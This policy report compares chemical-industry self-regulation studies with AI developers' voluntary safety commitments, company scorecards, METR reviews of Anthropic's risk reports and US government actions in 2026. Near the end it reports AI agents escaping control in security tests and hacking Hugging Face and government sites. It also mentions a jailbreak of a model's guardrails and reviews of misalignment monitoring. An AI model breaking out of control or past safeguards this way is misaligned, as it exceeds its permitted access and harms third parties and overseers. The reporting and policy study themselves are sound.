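Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used instrumental variables to address selection. If local politics in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Companies join as a whole, so if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. A researcher can therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict a plant's membership. The method fails if engineers in New Jersey teach their Louisiana colleagues how to pollute less, because the pressure in New Jersey would then affect pollution at the Louisiana plant whether or not Dow joined.

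The working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* shows how much the treatment of selection matters. In the raw figures, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. After an ordinary statistical adjustment for factors such as size, industry and past pollution, members' plants were roughly 20% dirtier than similar non-member plants. Using the instruments to correct for selection reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which could have been due to chance.

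In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) use a larger sample and find a less favourable result than in the working paper. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly four years of progress. This might happen if membership relieved the outside pressure on a company to clean up. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, its exact size is less certain than the absence of any benefit, on which both versions agree. Even the most favourable end of the range for the working paper's main estimate was a reduction of only 2%.

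The working paper also tests Dawson and Segerson's prediction that a small group of firms will do enough to protect the whole industry while the rest free-ride. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found that membership improved plants' safety records. They used pollution rules as an instrument for membership, on the grounds that such rules push companies to join but do not themselves prevent accidents. The contrast with the pollution result makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. Managers therefore have strong reason to use other firms' good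 advice on preventing accidents. AI developers similarly have commercial reasons to prevent failures that would drive customers away, and weaker ones to guard against harm to strangers.

Responsible Care may also have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one chemical firm harms other firms. This spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. If the programme did protect the industry's reputation, companies got much of the benefit they wanted without having to pollute less. An overseer could make the same mistake as investors and relax because an industry has a programme.

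### What changed with outside certification

King and Lenox suspected that the programme lacked "informed outsiders" who could investigate a company and expose or punish it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by pointing out that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. From 2005, the association required every member to obtain certification from a third party.

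The change allowed a cleaner test. Researchers could measure how much members' pollution changed after certification and subtract the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If members' pollution fell by 10% and other plants' by 8%, researchers would attribute the extra 2 percentage points to certification. This method accounts for fixed differences between the groups, as long as both would have followed the same trend without certification.

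Certification had no discernible average effect on pollution, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found that certification had no significant average effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

| Study of Responsible Care | Plants | Period | Handling of selection | Result |
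|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Compares each firm with itself | No benefit to members' pollution, perhaps slower progress |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Instruments | Members' pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Instruments | Better accident record for members |
| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 | 1996–2010 | Members and others, before and after certification | No discernible effect on pollution |
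| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Members and others, before and after certification | No significant effect on accidents |

These results do not prove that outside checks are useless. Some companies probably prepared for certification before 2005, which would blur the comparison, and an average can hide improvement at some plants. A simpler explanation, though, is that certifiers check management systems, so they can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste and follows it. If the standard sets no limit on waste, a dirty plant can pass as long as its paperwork is in order.

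### Firms that promised to police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied companies that made a different kind of promise, to look for their own breaches of environmental law. Under a policy the EPA adopted in 1995, a company that found, reported and corrected a violation could expect a lighter penalty. The company was still subject to binding rules and inspections, so this was self-regulation alongside a regulator.

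Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that, on average, firms which disclosed violations and committed themselves to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these firms, which Toffel and Short judge was warranted. In an earlier version of the paper, however, the improvement was clear only among facilities that already had clean records, and not among those with a history of violations that had made the same commitment. A regulator that knows each firm's record can therefore use it to decide which commitments to believe.

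*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what led industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to keep their commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records tended not to follow through.

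The finding on threats casts doubt on using them to improve firms' conduct. Short and Toffel believe that an explicit threat can weaken a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that firms which promise only under threat never meant to change. In either case, a threat may be better at getting firms to sign up than at getting them to comply, as in Glachant's model. Overseers should therefore check promises made under threat more closely than those that firms volunteer.

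Two differences limit how far the study's findings apply to oversight without legal powers. The threats in the study concerned penalties that regulators could already impose on a particular facility, not a new law for a whole industry. The officials who monitored firms closely could also enter a site and penalise any violations they found, so the study cannot show whether firms would have responded as well to observers who needed permission to enter.

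### Features that go with real improvement

The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes what Andrew King thinks effective programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and an impartial evaluator, often a third party, assesses compliance. They also give members a forum for adjusting the rules.

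The statistical support for these features is uneven. It is strongest for an active regulator, because Short and Toffel could compare firms that had made the same sort of promise under heavier and lighter surveillance. The evidence for sanctions is less direct. Responsible Care had almost no sanctions and did not reduce members' pollution. The nuclear industry's institute was backed by a licensing agency and had a better reputation, but the two industries differ in many other ways. Studies of certification found no average gain from outside checks, which probably need a measurable standard to check against and a penalty for failing it.

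These comparisons don't measure the effect of a threatened law very well. They are much better evidence of what joining a voluntary programme adds. If fear of legislation makes every chemical company cut its pollution by an extra 5%, whether or not it belongs to a programme, a study that compares members with non-members will find no effect, even though the threat worked on all of them. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the years that King and Lenox studied. Fear of regulation may have contributed, but so may the new air-pollution standards that Congress had passed and companies' embarrassment at seeing their figures in a public inventory.

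### Measuring pollution and measuring AI safety

Researchers could reach these verdicts because pollution can be measured in pounds. They had data on thousands of plants, yearly figures from before the programmes began, and a large group of companies that never joined for comparison. Even so, they argued for more than a decade about whether 33/50 had worked. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

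Frontier AI has few developers, and most of them signed much the same commitments at about the same time, which leaves almost no others to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly to avoid this problem, which they say is typical of programmes in concentrated industries. Severe accidents are too rare to use as a measure, and King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of theirs for that reason.

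An overseer can still count some things, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before its release, or how many security breaches a developer suffered. Most of what it can count today is closer to Responsible Care's management practices than to an outcome such as pounds of arsenic emitted. For example, researchers can score how fully a developer has carried out the practices promised in its safety framework. Chemical companies adopted more than 100 practices of that kind, but their plants ended up no cleaner than those of companies that had not. Fully following its framework may make a developer safer, but nobody has a measure equivalent to emissions to check whether it does.

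The chemical data also came from mandatory reporting. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after Bhopal, and it covered companies whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. To find out whether AI developers' promises make a difference, governments will probably need a similar duty to report incidents and test results, and they will need it before the next round of promises so that they have a baseline for comparison.

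## Scorings of AI companies against their published commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Biden administration added that it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe" but did not say what it would do or when, which made the threat much vaguer than the one British newspapers had received in 1990.

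Some of the promises were specific enough to check. For instance, the companies agreed to let only staff whose jobs required it access unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported flaws. Other promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children", were almost too vague to check.

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a more definite commitment, which was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the promise to stop is much harder to check because only the company knows how close its unreleased models are to a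 threshold.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. They accepted evidence up to the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

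The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | One of the things promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by attacking them | Use independent experts for major releases | 35% |
| Sharing information | Join a forum on safety standards | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | Limit access to staff who need it | 17% |
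| Rewarding reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | 34% |
| Marking AI-made content | Watermark sound and images, or record their origin | 92% |
| Reporting to the public | Publish safety evaluations | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | Empower trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | Help citizens understand AI | 35% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper also gives a higher average for this commitment, 23%, because its tables credit Palantir with all three indicators while its text credits Palantir with none. Either figure is low for such an important safeguard, since a thief who copies the weights has the model and can remove its protections. But several of the eleven companies hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment made little sense for them.

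The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because all six Forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being one of the leading developers. Forum membership also directly earned most members a point under an indicator for sharing information about risks, but this accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the gap between members and non-members.

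### What companies do and what they publish

A company that guards its model weights well but tells nobody would score zero on the commitment to secure them, and a company that publishes a security policy and ignores it could get full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero on the others shows a lack of public evidence, not necessarily a broken promise. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on model weights, which suggests the others could say more without helping thieves.

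The scoring can also be too generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise, because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test. Companies that don't generate sound or images passed most of the watermarking indicators automatically. The average among the eight that do was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

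All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. If companies mostly did things that helped them anyway, their scores are weak evidence that the commitments influenced them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they have changed because of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

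### Twelve frameworks and an index

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. In December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, ten from the sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments and one each from Magic and NVIDIA. Ten months after the Paris deadline, the list still had none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. More than a third of the original signatories had thus failed to meet the easiest of the Seoul commitments, which was to publish a framework.

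METR also compared the frameworks' contents. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. These counts show only whether a framework covers a subject, not how well. Cohere's framework, for example, dealt mainly with risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's covered weapons and AI systems that automate AI research.

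The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, attempts to judge quality. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic had the highest average grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The grades below, from the institute's summary, cover four of the six areas. "Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

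| Company | Safety framework | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

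Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, as one would expect if publishing information is easier than solving the underlying problem.

The experts' comments are more useful to an overseer than the letter grades. They objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's own safety advisers, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind could tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' consent. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. An overseer could raise each of these points with the company concerned and ask for a specific change, as a central bank would.

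The index has weaknesses of its own. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise as they could repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so they may have missed marks for unpublished practices. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

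Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a different safety index, which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A tester can measure this without asking the company for documents. But a tester can't learn from a model's refusals whether someone could steal its weights, or what a more capable model is doing inside the company before release.

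### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Scoring a company against its own framework is also difficult because the company can rewrite the framework. All twelve frameworks on METR's list provide for updates. A company can reasonably use an update to drop a rule that new research has shown to be useless, but it can also drop a rule that has become inconvenient.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully keeping this promise. By then, its policy described in general terms which capabilities would require level 4, but it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023.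 A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in its main list of revisions. Anyone who checked the company only against its current policy would have found nothing wrong.

Other changes allowed companies to relax their safeguards in response to competitors. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Under Anthropic's policy in force that May, the company likewise "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent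 protection.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The company now plans instead to publish a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months, and to require approval from its leaders and board before major advances in capability. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made them conditional on competitors' behaviour. METR had previously credited all four, along with four other companies, with frameworks that set conditions for halting development.

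The companies' reasoning has some merit. If a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the same dangerous model may arrive a few months later with fewer precautions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier raises the standard for others by showing that safer practices are workable. In a reply to critics, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that this works far better when the company is ahead. He also defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

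Amodei lists business disadvantages that Anthropic has accepted without a law requiring it to. Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and competitors use their own looser rules as a selling point. The company had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months. These examples come from the company's own chief executive, but they show it accepting some safeguards that hurt its business even though rivals did not. They also suggest that companies do lose business to less careful rivals, a loss the formal models represent as a parameter.

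Critics answer that a promise to stop was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping was hard. The index's reviewers described the changes as a "moving goalpost". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, and says the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He also points out that if the list Anthropic published for the whole industry describes what safety requires, and Anthropic does less, then by its own account it is not doing enough.

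Clauses about rivals can also let small increases in risk add up to a large one. Suppose one careless developer creates a 5% chance of disaster each year, and each of five others would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each of the five can truthfully say that its own contribution is small compared with the existing risk, but if they all relax their safeguards, the total doubles to about 10%. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival limits this effect but does not remove it, because the other companies still measure themselves against the least careful one.

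An overseer can learn from a conditional promise when a company is likely to stop cooperating, which it can't learn from an absolute promise that the company later abandons. A developer that promises to match its rivals' safeguards may keep strict ones if the overseer can show that the rivals have kept theirs, which requires reliable information about all of them. Amodei has also called for the government to have the power to block model releases. If he means it, threatening such a law would give an overseer little leverage over Anthropic.

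### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain, so its value depends on whether outsiders can test the explanations. METR, a private organisation with no public mandate, reviewed several of them in 2026, but it needed Anthropic's agreement to do so. Its reviews still come closer than any other published evidence to an assessment of a frontier developer from the inside.

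The early reviews showed that criticism could change a document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in March, Anthropic shared the report's full text, including five passages it removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research. It concluded at first that the section did not adequately support its argument that the risk was low. METR then prepared an updated review in anticipation of changes, which it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This sequence of assessment, objection and correction would be familiar to a central bank, though Anthropic had to correct a written argument, which costs less than building a second data centre.

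In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

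A good score does not guarantee that risk will stay low. If the risk is low because models are limited, it can rise as the models improve, even while the company carries out every practice in its framework.

The reviewers also saw examples, left out of Anthropic's public report, that bore on how well the company monitored its models. These made Jurkovic and colleagues think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues allowed that a company might have good security but not describe it publicly, to avoid helping thieves. In this case, though, the omitted material showed a weakness, and an outsider working from the public report would have scored the company too generously. This is only one case, but it is rare for anyone to be able to compare the two versions.

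Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or vetoed its publication. To its credit, it did neither, even though the review was unflattering, and METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the rest, and readers cannot know how many went unpublished.

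In November METR published a second, more intensive assessment, for which Anthropic supplied internal data and let researchers interview its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since February to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a company both sets a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, it is unclear who could settle a disagreement of this kind.

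This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. The public version of METR's wider study of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research left out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to METR's statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

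That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing the information to a public overseer that could keep it confidential. Unlike many central banks, METR had no legal right to the information and saw only what Anthropic chose to share.

### The missing comparison group

None of these exercises can isolate the effect of a threat of regulation. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and only after they had signed. They had no scores from early 2023 for comparison, and no similar company that the White House had ignored. Every leading American AI developer was hearing from the same politicians and facing the same proposed laws.

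The index includes companies that never signed the White House commitments, and their grades are much worse. The top four of its nine companies signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral signed only the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba and DeepSeek signed neither. The difference in grades can't be credited to the signatures, because the top four are also large American developers, while most of the others are foreign, release models for anyone to download, or both. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has more extensive AI legislation than the other companies' home countries.

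Comparing the same companies over time is more promising. The threat of a federal law in the United States weakened after January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and his administration encouraged companies to police themselves. Over the following eighteen months, the leading developers weakened their promises to pause, as one would expect if fear of a law had sustained those promises. But competition also intensified, and models came closer to the thresholds at which a promise to pause would start to constrain their developers. Either change could have led developers to weaken their promises even if the threat of a law had stayed the same.

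Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as deadlines under European and American state laws approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers found that some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The number of published frameworks rose over this period, but the number of unconditional promises to pause fell.

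## Observation of the United States in 2026: voluntary testing, sudden restrictions and a White House Accord

Between May and November 2026, the US government tried several ways of influencing AI developers, from voluntary testing to a sudden ban on foreign access to two models. It dealt with the same few companies each time, so the order of events gives some idea of which kinds of pressure they responded to.

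### The May testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before release if their developers agree. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit President Trump's AI plan.

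By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, looking mainly for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It could test models directly, which gave it better evidence than most overseers get without legal powers. Central banks, for example, judged payment systems largely from documents and conversations. But CAISI needed each developer's permission to test, and it could not order anyone to change or delay a model.

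The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The catalyst was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting security flaws that the company at first offered it only to selected partners. The three companies almost certainly did not negotiate their agreements in a day, so those reports do not explain why they signed. Officials may have privately warned them earlier that a mandatory review was possible.

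CAISI's position was weak. Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have given it permanent legal standing, so it depended on the administration's goodwill. In April the White House had forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. Officials were reportedly uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. An overseer needs some distance from the firms it judges, but a director who can lose the job over such a dispute is not independent of the White House.

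### The executive order of 2 June

The administration disagreed internally about how far to go. Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed a version in private on 2 June. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical, so it is unclear what effect Sacks's concerns had.

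The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that they also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order created no new mandatory rules, so a developer did not need a licence and could release its model without the review.

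The order did direct the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Lawyers nevertheless expected the voluntary review to have some influence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, because the framework could become a foundation for firmer oversight. Such advice can give a voluntary scheme some of the force of a rule, because cautious companies prepare for laws their lawyers expect.

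The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Congress promoting proposals that went further, including mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when Semafor asked whether Congress could pass something that year.

Within about a week of the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There is a real justification for secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can break into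 would help criminals. But secrecy also prevents researchers and customers from checking whether the government applies the same test to every company.

OpenAI and other companies told officials it was important to preserve CAISI's power. Firms rarely defend their overseer. They may have found the centre's tests useful, or preferred a familiar civilian body to security agencies that might delay a release.

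### The restrictions on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

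Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with guardrails that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. The government acted after a trusted partner reported a "jailbreak", a way around those guardrails. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government had singled out one company for a common fault, though the fault may have mattered more in Fable because the underlying model was more capable.

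The department let approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June. In a letter that Bloomberg saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. The government had obtained these promises in 18 days, whereas the threat of regulation had taken more than a decade to produce a binding limit for European carmakers.

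The episode also affected OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said publicly that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". This is some of the clearest evidence that government pressure changed a developer's conduct in 2026, because the company gave the request as its reason and made clear that it disliked the arrangement. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory review in the same month, which suggests that it objected less to review itself than to the lack of settled rules.

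The Commerce Department's action fell on a single firm and took effect at once without a new law, two features that worked well for London's Takeover Panel and America's nuclear regulator. But a bidder could read the Takeover Code before making a bid, whereas Anthropic had no published standard for how resistant to jailbreaks its guardrails had to be.

That affects what a developer will do to avoid such a penalty. Suppose a suspension would cost a company 100 and a stronger guardrail would cost it 10. If the guardrail cuts the chance of a suspension from 20% to 5%, it saves the company 15 on average and is worth installing. If the company cannot tell what officials will object to, it may expect the guardrail to cut the chance only to 15%. The saving is then 5, which is less than the guardrail costs, so the company does better to take the risk even though a suspension would cost it as much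 as before.

Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI only weeks before the restrictions, so cooperation did not protect it. Ghaffary and Eastland call the directive the government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations, and note that it raised legal questions about using export controls for this purpose.

### The July break-ins and the August tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped human control during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models. In September OpenAI said its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies and tried to reach an Australian government site, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own agents.

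These disclosures did more than any overseer had to put AI legislation on the agenda. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills from members of both parties, including one from late July that would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and California later sued the company. The serious threat of a law followed an alarming event, as it had in the newspaper and nuclear cases.

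The administration finished the tests it had ordered in June, which measure how capable a model is of hacking. Developers can choose whether to take part. A White House official announced that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The administration had ordered this framework before the July break-ins, and it only partly addresses them. The results are relevant because a model that is bad at hacking is unlikely to break into anything. But they do not show whether a capable model will hack without instructions, which was the problem in July. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there was still no standard process for testing the safety of agents that act in the real world, according to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së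 inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an article on the Albanian news site 24-ore.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, Astra 6.1, after it failed to meet safety standards in the company's own testing. Giving up a finished product is much better evidence of restraint than publishing a framework, but it is hard to say what prompted the decision. OpenAI was under investigation, its agents had just caused it further embarrassment, and its president was due at the White House the next day. It may also simply have judged the model unsafe.

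By then the heads of several AI companies were asking for restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Two days later Trump wrote that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them, and he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax". AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) describes Trump as leading the opposition to the companies' calls for oversight.

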